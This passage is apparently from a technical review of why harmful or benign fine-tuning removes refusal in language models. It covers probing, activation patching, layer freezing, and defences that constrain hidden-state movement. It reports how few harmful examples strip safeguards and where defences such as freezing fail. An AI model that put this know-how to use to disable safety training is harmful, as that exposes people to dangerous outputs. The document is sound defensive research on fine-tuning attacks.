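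The obedience result alone shows that a model can lose refusal without harmful and benign prompts merging. The drop after harmful training is better evidence for merging, but it has at least two other explanations. First, the distinction may have moved to a new direction, where a frozen probe would miss it but a newly trained one might find it. Second, the last token's hidden state in the upper layers carries information about the coming reply. Leong and colleagues copied hidden states from harmful prompts into closely matched benign ones, and found that information about the harmful words reaches the last token at around layer 14 and becomes a refusal signal in later layers. A model that is about to comply with every prompt has no such signal, so the probes' failure above layer 19 may be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause.

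Harmful training also moved the hidden states of harmful prompts much further than those of benign prompts, while obedience training moved both by about the same distance. Leong and colleagues infer that the obedience shift was perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't establish this, since both kinds of prompt could have moved equally far along that direction. But that would probably have lowered the probes' F1 score, which depends on a fixed threshold, and their performance barely changed.

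### Six models after harmful fine-tuning

The broadest evidence against merging comes from Lee and colleagues, who fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which removed refusal. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo 2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They trained linear probes on the original models at four depths, between 30% and 75% of the way through the layers, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. With three training runs per model, this gave the 72 combinations of model, depth and run described earlier.

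Lee and colleagues chose the prompts to make the test difficult. Researchers often take harmful prompts from AdvBench and benign ones from Alpaca, but these differ so much in wording that a classifier using only word frequencies can separate them with an AUROC of 0.992. Lee and colleagues instead took both kinds from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with safety-rated replies. The 200 harmful prompts had replies with a severity rating of at least 2, and the 200 benign prompts had only safe replies.

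The conversion derived earlier turns each AUROC into a lower bound on separation, measured as a half-divergence. The table also includes results for models before fine-tuning and for word frequencies alone.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of six fine-tuned models, frozen probe, same prompts as in its training | 0.750–0.995 | 0.29–0.90 |
| Hidden states of fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, frozen probe, separate prompts | 0.824–0.942 | 0.41–0.66 |
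| Hidden states of three original chat models, new probe | 0.946–0.976 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Hidden states of the pretrained models behind those three, new probe | 0.907–0.944 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Word frequencies, no language model | 0.834–0.846 | 0.42–0.45 |

Sampling error aside, even an AUROC of 0.750 means that some linear rule could flag harmful prompts at least 29 percentage points more often than benign ones. But the first row probably overstates the separation, because Lee and colleagues tested these probes on the prompts used to train them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.997 after fine-tuning attacks that used 5 to 100 harmful examples. Probes on the original model reached only 0.958 to 0.973 on prompts outside their training data. These attacks are unlikely to have made harmful and benign prompts easier to separate, so the higher figure suggests that the probes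 had partly memorised their training prompts.

This problem doesn't affect the second row, since Lee and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing and excluded any that might have appeared in the fine-tuning data. The minimum separations in that row are also conservative. An AUROC of 0.824 would correspond to a separation of about 0.49, rather than 0.41, if the scores of both kinds of prompt were normally distributed with equal spread.

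### Vocabulary and pretraining

If a model represents topics, a probe can achieve a high AUROC by detecting them, because prompts about poison are more often harmful than prompts about poetry. Word frequencies alone gave an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on Lee and colleagues' main set of prompts. The frozen probes did better in 67 of the 72 combinations, so most of them detected more than vocabulary.

The margin was smaller in the test on separate prompts. Classifying by word frequencies gave an AUROC of 0.813, and the frozen probes ranged from 0.824 to 0.942. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.02, so the strongest probe clearly beat word frequencies, but the weakest may have been no better.

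Separation by vocabulary still counts against merging as defined here, because a readout could use it to refuse selectively. But it doesn't show that a model represents harm. A model whose only information about harm is its correlation with certain topics could pass a probing test but might fail on a benign question about poison or a harmful request in innocent words.

Lee and colleagues trained new probes on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B and both OLMo 2 models: the pretrained version, which had received no safety training, and the chat version. They gave both versions the same input tokens. Probes on the chat version had a higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation that survives fine-tuning is a property of the pretrained model.

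This weakens one argument against merging. Safety training adds so little to the AUROC that fine-tuning could erase the entire addition and still leave a high value. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.915 and 0.944, depending on the layer, while the fine-tuned chat model scored between 0.824 and 0.942 on the separate prompts. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two tests used different prompts and different kinds of probe. Still, they are consistent with the narrower hypothesis that fine-tuning merges harmful and benign prompts only along the directions that safety training strengthened and that the readout uses.

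### Drift past the threshold

The probes' thresholds performed much worse than their rankings, with an accuracy of at most 60% in 49 of the 72 combinations. The test on separate prompts gave a similar result. For the frozen probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts ranged from 50% to 85%, with a mean of 60%.

Another of Lee and colleagues' tests shows which way the scores shifted. It used 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, so a probe that called every prompt benign would be right a third of the time. Some of the frozen probes on Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B were right 33% or 34% of the time. These probes still ranked prompts well, so nearly all scores had probably fallen below the threshold. Harmful prompts now scored where benign prompts used to, and benign prompts generally scored even lower.

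The rank correlation between score movement and threshold accuracy is −0.80, which supports the view that drift explains the probes' errors. The relationship is partly automatic, though, because a large enough shift in one direction must move one of the groups past a fixed threshold.

The correlation does much less to explain why the models stopped refusing, because refusal was near zero after all of these training runs and so could not vary with the amount of drift. At some layers, a frozen probe with its original threshold still classified up to 95% of prompts correctly. Most harmful prompts there must have stayed on the harmful side of the threshold, yet the model complied. A model can therefore stop refusing without drift along the probe's direction at a given layer. In those cases, the change that ended refusal must be in other directions, at other tokens or in later layers.

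### Harmfulness and compliance

If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, fine-tuning could change one without the other. Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing a prompt's hidden state with two averages, one for harmful prompts the model refuses and one for benign prompts it accepts. They interpret closeness to the first average as a sign that the model represents the prompt as harmful when measured at the user's last word, and as a sign that it will tend to refuse when measured at the prompt's last token.

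Their finding that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the harmfulness measure is especially relevant to merging, because the attack trains the model to treat harmful requests like ordinary ones. In Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, Llama 2's harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. A large change along the refusal direction could therefore cause little change along the harmfulness direction.

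The overview on the paper's project page goes further and says the refusal measure also barely changed. If so, the hidden states at both tokens would still resemble those of a model that refuses, and the change in behaviour would have to come from the readout. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the last-token hidden states of harmful prompts moved towards compliance after benign fine-tuning. Harmful and benign training data may remove refusal in different ways, as the two attacks on Llama 2 seemed to do.

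Zhao and colleagues examined several tokens around the end of the user's request, and hidden states clustered by harmfulness in all of their models only at the request's final token. Removing the template tokens that follow it made models refuse far fewer harmful prompts, which suggests that refusal often forms at those later tokens. Zhao and colleagues also consider whether the model misjudges the harmfulness of the prompts it answers wrongly, in which case clustering by behaviour would be clustering by mistaken judgements of harm. Their steering experiments, described earlier, are evidence against this.

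Zhang and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 harmful prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts. They computed the compliance direction from replies, subtracting the average hidden state over refusals from the average over harmful replies to the same prompts. The rise in compliance after benign fine-tuning began only in the middle layers.

This measurement covered only harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether all prompts shifted together or harmful prompts moved towards benign ones. The plots of both kinds of prompt are more informative, and the two groups stayed apart in them. If a straight line separates two groups in a plot of principal components, a linear rule must also separate them in the full space, because each axis of the plot is a linear combination of the original coordinates.

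The plots therefore show that these prompts did not merge. But if the harmful prompts differed from the benign ones as obviously as AdvBench differs from Alpaca, a difference in wording could explain the gap.

Because the two directions are nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that judging harm and deciding to comply are independent processes. The angle alone doesn't establish this, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, 2025) shows that intervening on one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other. Later layers combine coordinates nonlinearly, so the effect of a change along one direction may depend on the hidden state's position along the other.

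### A reported collapse in guard models

The most dramatic evidence for merging comes from guard models, which are trained to screen prompts before another system acts on them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three of them: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B and WildGuard, which is based on Mistral-7B. They trained each model for three passes over 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples.

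They compared last-token hidden states at the final layer. The distance in the table below is between the average harmful and average benign hidden state. The Fisher score divides that distance by the combined spread of the two groups. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the prompts' positions relative to one another match those in the original model, with 1 for a perfect match. The first three rows come from classifying replies to 20 harmful prompts by searching for key phrases.

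| Measure, before → after fine-tuning | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Complied | 0% → 0% | 5% → 10% | 0% → 5% |
| Neither | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| Distance between averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| CKA with original model | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

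Hossain and colleagues interpret the Granite Guardian result as the complete destruction of the boundary between harmful and benign prompts. They suggest that guard models concentrate safety information in a few directions, which makes them efficient but easy to damage. On this account, a general chat model would be less vulnerable because it spreads the information more widely.

A simpler explanation for the figures is that the model broke. It did not comply with any of the harmful prompts, and Hossain and colleagues describe its output as incoherent and off-topic. A distance of 0.00 would also be very unusual in a working model, because two different sets of prompts almost never have the same average hidden state, even if both are benign.

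All the zeros would follow if the analysis had recorded every hidden state in the fine-tuned model as a vector of zeros, perhaps because a numerical error produced invalid values and the code replaced them. The distance, the Fisher score and CKA would then be zero, and so would the cosine similarity between each prompt's old and new hidden states, which Hossain and colleagues also report as 0.00. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by looking at the hidden states of two unrelated prompts.

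It would also undermine their main evidence about the cause. Movement within the directions they associate with safety was 77% as large as the total movement. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning had targeted those directions. If the new hidden states were all zero, the 77% would only measure how much of the original hidden states lay in those directions.

The model's hidden states were identical for all prompts, so every pair of prompts merged, not only harmful and benign ones. The merging hypothesis is meant to explain how a model can stop refusing but still answer normally, and this model no longer answered normally.

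LlamaGuard gives weak support at best. Its Fisher score and the distance between its averages both fell, but refusals rose from one in 20 to three in 20. Guard models also normally respond with a verdict such as "unsafe" rather than a refusal, which may be why the original LlamaGuard's replies fell into neither category 90% of the time. Searching for refusal phrases may be a poor test of whether such a model still classifies prompts correctly.

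WildGuard's refusals fell from seven in 20 to one in 20. On a larger test with prompts from four benchmarks, the rate of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, so the model probably did become less safe. Although the distance between the two groups' averages fell by 28%, as it would if they had partly merged, the Fisher score rose slightly, so the groups' spread must have fallen by about 31%. The hidden states had apparently contracted by a similar proportion overall, which alone would not make the prompts any harder for a linear rule to separate. Hossain and colleagues attribute WildGuard's loss of safety to a disrupted decision process in one passage and to an eroded boundary in another, and the Fisher score fits the first explanation better.

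The prompts limit what these comparisons can establish. The 40 harmful entries contained 38 different prompts, but the 40 benign entries contained only 20, all factual questions. Factual questions differ from requests for help with a crime in form as well as in harmfulness. In the behavioural test, a single prompt changed the result by five percentage points.

The Fisher score is also a poor guide to how well a probe could separate the groups. It divides by the spread across all dimensions, but a rule that classifies prompts along the line between the two averages is affected only by the spread along that line. LlamaGuard's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. If these varied equally and independently, each group's total spread would be about 64 times its standard deviation along any one line. A Fisher score of 0.47 would then put the averages about 60 standard deviations apart, and a linear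 rule could separate the groups perfectly. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true distance could be far lower. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 therefore doesn't show that a probe would have performed any worse.

Hossain and colleagues argue that measures such as CKA and the Fisher score predict safety better than the amount of drift does, but their table gives little support for this. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had the same CKA after fine-tuning, yet their refusal rates moved in opposite directions. The third model may not have produced valid measurements.

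### Overlapping representations

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the probing results. In five models from the Llama and Qwen families, the researchers found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions of the hidden-state space. They found no linear subspace (a set of directions and their combinations) that captured safety alone.

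Most of their experiments concern weights. In one, they identified the directions in which alignment training had changed a model's weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than keeping the part along random directions did. The directions mattered for learning in general, not specifically for safety.

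A probe can separate harmful from benign prompts even when the regions they occupy overlap. Suppose the hidden states of both groups vary widely along the same hundred directions, according to topic, length and style, and that their averages differ along one further direction in which neither group varies much. Comparing where the two groups mostly lie would show almost complete overlap, but a linear rule using the further direction would separate them almost perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues give good reason to doubt defences that try to isolate a safety subspace, but their result does not show that harmful and benign prompts have merged.

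### Where merging remains possible

The evidence that harmful and benign prompts do not merge completely is strongest for LoRA training on harmful examples, where six models with different origins kept a usable linear distinction between the two kinds of prompt in their early and middle layers. The evidence is more limited for fine-tuning on ordinary data, where the plots from Zhang and colleagues cover only one model. The LoRA results also might not apply to full fine-tuning, which damaged refusal far more in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

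Even a nearly perfect probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects. A fine-tuned chat model on which a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.93 could be in much the same state as a pretrained model that never learned to refuse. An intervention is needed to test whether the readout can still turn this information into refusal, such as replacing the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original model's and observing the reply.

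Averages over many kinds of harm can also hide local failures. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Suppose a tenth of the harmful prompts in a test concern fraud, and fine-tuning merges these with benign prompts while leaving the others perfectly separate. The AUROC would fall only to 0.95, so anyone monitoring just the overall figure would miss that the model could no longer distinguish fraud from ordinary requests.

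Depth is the hardest problem in interpreting these results. Lee and colleagues probed no deeper than three-quarters of the way through each model (layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), so they would have missed any merging in later layers. Leong and colleagues did find that frozen probes failed in the upper layers of Llama 2. But if harmful and benign prompts are separate at layer 24 and indistinguishable at layer 30, the layers in between have removed the difference. This counts as merging if we examine the hidden states at layer 30, but as a readout failure if we examine them at layer 24, because the later layers are then part of the readout.

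## Does limiting movement preserve refusal? Intervention experiments

Researchers can test which changes make a fine-tuned model stop refusing by replacing its hidden states or limiting how far those states move during training. If this movement causes the loss of refusal, reversing it should restore refusal and preventing it should preserve refusal. Reversing it has worked well, but preventing it has worked in some experiments and failed in others, depending on which layers, directions and prompts the researchers constrained.

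### Restoring the original hidden states

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, then lets the computation continue. Lee and colleagues gave the same harmful prompts to an original chat model and its fine-tuned copy. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original model's, for every token of the prompt and at every step of the reply. The layers above kept their fine-tuned weights, so a refusal would show that those layers could still act on the original hidden states.

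Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 92–96% to zero across three training runs. Patching in the original model's hidden states at layer 12 restored the rate to at most 5%, compared with 77–91% at layer 15 and 90–93% at layer 18. The changes in layers 13 to 15 therefore seem decisive, since the model still complied when the original states were inserted before those layers but mostly refused when they were inserted after them. All six models showed a similar jump, between 47% and 81% of the way through their layers. As a control, Lee and colleagues inserted the original model's hidden states for a benign prompt, and refusal stayed near zero.

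At layer 15, the fine-tuned readout refuses at least 77% of harmful prompts when it receives the original hidden states, and none when it receives the fine-tuned ones. The harmful drift at that layer must therefore be at least 0.77 for any class H that contains this readout. This calculation is original to this reference, and it treats the hidden states of all tokens as a single input because the patch replaced all of them. The changes in the upper layers alone did not end refusal, though they may have contributed once the hidden states below had moved.

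### Freezing the lower layers

Freezing the early layers did not protect refusal in the experiment mentioned earlier, although we might expect it to if the decisive changes happen by layer 15. Lee and colleagues trained only layers 18 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, and refusal still fell to between 0% and 1%.

Frozen layers compute the same hidden states for a given prompt before and after fine-tuning. Drift in layers 0 to 17 is therefore zero for every token, class of rules and measure of distance, and harmful and benign prompts are exactly as separable there as before. By Result 3, the entire fall of at least 91 percentage points must come from the readout term, which covers changes above the measured layer.

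| | All layers trainable | Layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 0% | 0–1% |
| Harmful drift at layer 15 | At least 0.77 | 0 |
| First measured layer where patching restores at least half of refusal | 15 | 27 or 28 |
| Replies that a safety classifier rates unsafe | 94–98% | 89–92% |

Patching also located the damage in the model trained with its lower layers frozen. Inserting the original model's hidden states at layers 18, 21 or 24 restored almost no refusal, and refusal rose sharply only when they were inserted at layer 27 or 28. Lee and colleagues then did the reverse, copying the partly frozen model's hidden states at layer 28 into the original model. This reduced the original model's refusal rate from 93–95% to zero, while hidden states from a model fine-tuned on benign data left it at 78–85%. Training could therefore remove refusal at locations other than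 where the damage first occurred.

The same thing happened when they trained all the weights in layers 18 to 31 directly instead of using LoRA. They also tested SPPFT, a published defence that freezes a band of middle layers, on the four models for which its developers had identified which layers to freeze. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%.

Freezing made replies less harmful in some models, even though explicit refusals disappeared. In OLMo-2-13B, 23–63% of replies were unsafe with the lower layers frozen, compared with 89–95% without freezing. Some replies condemned the request without using a standard refusal phrase. For instance, when asked for a program that steals company data, the partly frozen Llama model repeated the request and called it illegal and unethical. Across the six models, the share of replies that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. For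 Llama the share was only 9%, so its loss of refusal was a real loss of safety and not just a change of wording.

Training the upper layers also reduces refusal more in some models than in others. When Lee and colleagues trained only the last layer, Llama's refusal rate still fell to 0–3%, but OLMo-2-13B continued to refuse 90–96% of harmful prompts and gave no unsafe replies.

### When freezing helps

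Freezing the lower layers protected refusal better when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. Each range in the table covers three training runs. The last column is a control in which Lee and colleagues froze the same number of top layers instead.

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Refusal, upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
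| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

For Llama, freezing preserved refusal with up to ten harmful examples but had failed by 25. When five harmful examples were mixed with 95 benign ones, refusal stayed at 74–92%, compared with 0–10% without freezing, and the model learned the benign task almost as well. With 15 harmful examples out of 100, refusal fell to 8–14%. Freezing could therefore help a company whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but it would not stop someone who can choose how many to include.

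At layer 17 of the partly frozen Llama model, drift is zero after fine-tuning on either five or 100 harmful examples. Yet the model refuses more than 90% of harmful prompts in the first case and almost none in the second, so no measure of distance at that layer can distinguish the two models.

### The same distance, more harm

An alternative to freezing layers is to train them all but penalise movement of the hidden states. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha et al., 2026) tested whether this would preserve refusal. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on harmful examples with a penalty, across all layers, for moving hidden states away from those of the original model. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance from the original hidden states stayed at about 35, but the share of replies that a moderation model classified as harmful rose from 12% to 59%.

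Ordinary training on benign data moved the hidden states further than this harmful training did, yet the benignly trained model stayed safer. The comparison does not show that harmful training naturally causes less movement, because Lu and colleagues applied the penalty only to the harmful run.

Both findings make sense because distance measures how far the hidden states move but not in which direction, and in the running example only movement along the refusal score affected refusal. Training can redirect the movement towards compliance while keeping the hidden states at the same distance from their starting points.

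Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's weights. When they penalised changes to the weights in a similar test, harmful replies rose from 8% to 73% while the distance from the original weights fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. A limit on weight changes, like the one in Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3, can still guarantee safety if it is tight enough. These limits kept the weights closer to the original than ordinary benign training did, but they were too loose to prevent the damage.

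Neither result contradicts Result 3, which measures drift by H-divergence. An average distance of 35 could correspond to a large or small H-divergence, and the H-divergence could have risen during training while the average distance stayed the same.

### Anchoring the final hidden state

Lu and colleagues propose a narrower constraint. Before fine-tuning, they record the original model's final-layer hidden state at the last token of a few harmful prompts, which they call anchors. During fine-tuning, they minimise

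task loss + *w* × average over anchors of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²,

where *h* is the anchor's current hidden state, *h*₀ is the original one, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. They used eight anchors and a weight of 50 in their main experiments.

Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. Without a defence, an average of 70.7% of replies to new harmful prompts were harmful. With the anchors, the average fell to 5.7%, and average task performance was almost unchanged (78.2, compared with 78.1 without a defence). When harmful examples made up 30% of the data for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, one of the four tasks, 7.3% of replies were harmful with the anchors. Even a single anchor reduced the share to about 6% in the standard sentiment task.

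The penalty worked only when applied at the final layer, where it left 5.8% of replies harmful. Applying it at layer 2 left 76.8% harmful, and applying it at layer 30 left 55.9%. This agrees with the freezing experiments, because holding hidden states in place at an earlier layer does not stop training from changing the layers above it.

At the final layer, the readout for the first token of the reply is little more than an output matrix, which Lu and colleagues treat as frozen. The readout term for that token is therefore zero, so keeping the hidden state in place also preserves the probability that the reply will open with a refusal. This reasoning covers only the anchored prompts and the first token. Experiments, rather than this argument, show that other prompts and whole replies are also protected.

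Lu and colleagues say so few anchors suffice because other harmful prompts have similar final hidden states. The mean squared difference from a question about making a bomb was about 2.5 for other harmful prompts and 6.8 for benign ones. But the benign prompts came from the film-review task, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between a question and a review. A harder test would use benign questions about dangerous subjects, whose hidden states might also be close to those of the anchors. If so, the penalty could preserve any tendency the original model had to refuse these questions, though it probably would not add new refusals.

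### Constraining the refusal direction

Other methods leave most movement free and restrict only the directions that seem to matter for refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, use the method of Arditi and colleagues to compute a refusal direction *r* for each layer of the original model. During fine-tuning they minimise

task loss + α × Σ |*r*·*h* − *r*·*h*₀|,

where the sum covers every layer and every token of the training replies. The term *r*·*h* is the hidden state's position along the refusal direction, so movement perpendicular to *r* costs nothing.

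Three chat models were fine-tuned on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. The table shows the average success rate of six kinds of harmful request, four of them jailbreaks. A request counts as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of safe phrases.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
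| Weak constraint, last layer only | 48.3% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
| Weak constraint, all layers | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong constraint, early epochs only | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early constraint and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Every constrained run scored within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoning task. A strong constraint throughout training made the models even safer but reduced their gains on the task. Du and colleagues therefore applied the strong constraint only at the start, when the refusal direction rotated fastest, and then switched to ordinary fine-tuning.

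The constraint was less effective against deliberately harmful data. When Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to Llama 2's training data, attack success was 67.1% without a defence, 56.0% with the weak constraint and 39.8% with the strong early one. Adding the 1,000 safety examples to the strong early constraint reduced it to 15.2%. With the safety examples alone it was 46.4%, so the two measures worked much better together than separately. There is no run with safety examples alone for Llama 3, so it is hard to say how much of the fall from 37.9% to 9.2% in the table depended on the constraint.

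Constraining all layers worked better than constraining only the last. This seems to conflict with the results for anchoring, but the two methods constrain different things. Lu and colleagues fix the whole final hidden state for harmful prompts. Du and colleagues fix one coordinate of it, mostly on benign text, so training can still change the other coordinates that affect the reply. Their comparison also varies the strength of the constraint along with its location, because a sum over 32 layers penalises movement more than a single layer does at the same α.

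### Constraining a refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several directions at once. They leave all the model's weights frozen and instead train small edits to its hidden states at selected layers. If *P* projects a vector onto the directions associated with refusal in the original model, the objective is

task loss + *w* × average of ‖*P*(*h*′ − *h*)‖²,

where *h* and *h*′ are a hidden state before and after the edit at that layer. The penalty applies only to the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace. It doesn't cover movement that arrives from earlier layers, so an edit that looks harmless at one layer could still become movement in the refusal subspace at a later one.

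After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 70.5% of harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. Circuit breakers and RepBend, two existing defences that also act on hidden states, had compliance rates of 23.0% and 12.0%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was lower with RefusalGuard (67.0%) than with LoRA (76.0%). When the training data were mathematics problems instead of harmful examples, AdvBench compliance was 36.0% with LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard, and the loss of accuracy was under two percentage points.

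LoRA changes the model's weights while RefusalGuard only edits hidden states, so LoRA is not the best comparison. A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B varied only the penalty's weight. Attack success fell from 41% with no penalty to 12% at a weight of 0.1 and 7% at 0.5. A combined measure of usefulness fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and 0.749. The drop in attack success is good evidence that the penalty itself preserves refusal.

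The near-zero compliance rates are harder to interpret. In the AdvBench test where RefusalGuard's compliance rate was 0.9%, Asif and Amiri report that 21% of replies received a maximum or near-maximum harmfulness rating. A refusal should not receive such a rating, so at least one measure must be unreliable. LoRA scored much worse on both measures, so the results support the ranking of the methods more than the exact rates.

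### Weighting the protected directions

Hossain and colleagues developed a similar penalty for guard models. From 80 labelled prompts, they find 32 directions at each of several layers that capture the difference between harmful and benign prompts and the main variation within each group. They then add this penalty to the task loss:

average over prompts of Σ (*f*ⱼ *u*ⱼ·(*h* − *h*₀))².

Here *u*ⱼ is one of the directions and *f*ⱼ is its weight. The whole penalty becomes stronger when reducing it conflicts with learning the task. Hossain and colleagues describe the weights as estimates of Fisher information, which would measure how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. But they calculate the weights from the average squared size of the hidden states along each direction, so a direction could receive a large weight without affecting refusal.

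WildGuard improved most clearly. After fine-tuning with the penalty, 3.6% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.2% before any fine-tuning. In the smaller test with 20 harmful prompts, it refused four with the penalty and one without. Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 with the penalty, nearly as many as before fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning had probably broken the model, so the recovery may show only that fine-tuning with the penalty did not break it.

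The improvement on WildGuard is unlikely to come from reduced movement at the final layer, because the average movement in the protected directions was almost the same without the penalty (17.21) as with it (17.17). Pulling hidden states towards their original positions also does not explain why the model became safer than the original. The penalty may have had a larger effect at earlier layers, or changed the direction of the movement rather than its size. It is also unclear whether weighting the directions helped, because there was no comparison without the weighting.

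WildGuard moved less in these directions than the other two guard models, yet it still lost most of its refusals under ordinary fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that the damage occurred in the decision process above the protected subspace. However, they measured movement at the final layer and trained only the attention and feed-forward weights, which leaves almost nothing trainable above that point. A simpler explanation is that WildGuard's movement of 17 units was enough to cause the loss. Hidden states have different scales in different models, so a movement small for LlamaGuard may be large for WildGuard.

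### Does the chosen direction explain the benefit?

The methods of Du and colleagues and of Asif and Amiri both preserve refusal while leaving most directions free, which suggests that the protected directions matter. Neither paper reports a control that penalises the same number of random directions with the same strength. That control is needed because any penalty can slow training, and slower training alone may preserve some refusal.

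Patching gives more direct evidence, and it shows that a single direction can capture nearly all of the drift relevant to refusal in one model but less than half of it in another. Lee and colleagues took the difference between the original and fine-tuned hidden states on a set of harmful prompts and found the single direction that accounted for most of it. Restoring only that part of the difference recovered 89% to 100% of the refusal that a full patch did in OLMo-2-13B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered between none and 39%, depending on the layer and training run.

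They also tried adding the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned models. The best version for Llama raised refusal of harmful prompts to only 37%. One version for Qwen2.5-14B raised it to 98%, almost the original rate. But the model then also refused 66% of plainly benign prompts, of which the original had refused none, apparently because their hidden states moved in the refusal direction too.

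### Would a better class of rules help?

Total distance moved predicts refusal poorly. The direction of movement matters more, as does whether the layers above can still change. A suitable class H can account for direction. In the running example, suppose benign training moves every harmful prompt's hidden state by 10 in a direction that doesn't affect refusal and lowers its refusal score by 0.5, while harmful training lowers the refusal score by 3 and changes nothing else. Suppose also that scores in the irrelevant direction are independent of the refusal score and have a standard deviation of 1.

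| | Benign training | Harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 10.01 | 3 |
| Harmful drift, all linear rules | Nearly 1 | 0.866 |
| Harmful drift, thresholds on the refusal score | 0.197 | 0.866 |
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 93% | 16% |

Both the distance and the H-divergence for all linear rules wrongly rank benign training as more damaging than harmful training. The H-divergence for thresholds on the refusal score ranks the two correctly because it ignores movement that doesn't change the score. A well-chosen H can answer the objection that benign training sometimes moves hidden states further than harmful training. The divergence would still be the same for a rise of 3 in the score as for a fall of 3, but a researcher can distinguish them by recording the sign of the change. Finding the right score is harder, and for Llama it would have to combine more than one direction.

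Drift in a frozen layer is zero for every class H, so no choice of H can answer the objection from freezing. The only solution is to measure drift at a later layer, above the changes that fine-tuning made.

If fine-tuning leaves the output matrix unchanged, the readout term for the first token is zero at the final layer. But the most relevant rule to include in H is then the one the output matrix applies, which gives the probability that the reply opens with a refusal. Comparing that rule's outputs before and after fine-tuning is almost the same as giving both models the harmful prompts and counting how often they refuse.

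## Can the fine-tuning data predict the loss of refusal?

Researchers can measure drift only after fine-tuning. A prediction made before training would be more useful, because a company could then clean or reject the dataset. The prediction would have to come from the data, the original model and the planned training settings.

Results 2 and 3 start from the drift on harmful prompts, which is unknown before training. Predicting it would require a bound on how far training on one set of prompts moves the hidden states of other prompts. Distances between prompts are not enough to give this bound. Suppose two datasets contain the same harmful prompts, but one pairs them with refusals and the other with harmful answers. Every distance between prompts is the same for both datasets, yet the first should strengthen refusal and the second should remove it.

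For one small training step, a standard approximation does connect the data to other prompts. If the step uses prompt *u*, reply *a* and learning rate η, the log-probability of a refusal *b* to a harmful prompt *v* changes by about

η ∇log *p*(*a* | *u*) · ∇log *p*(*b* | *v*),

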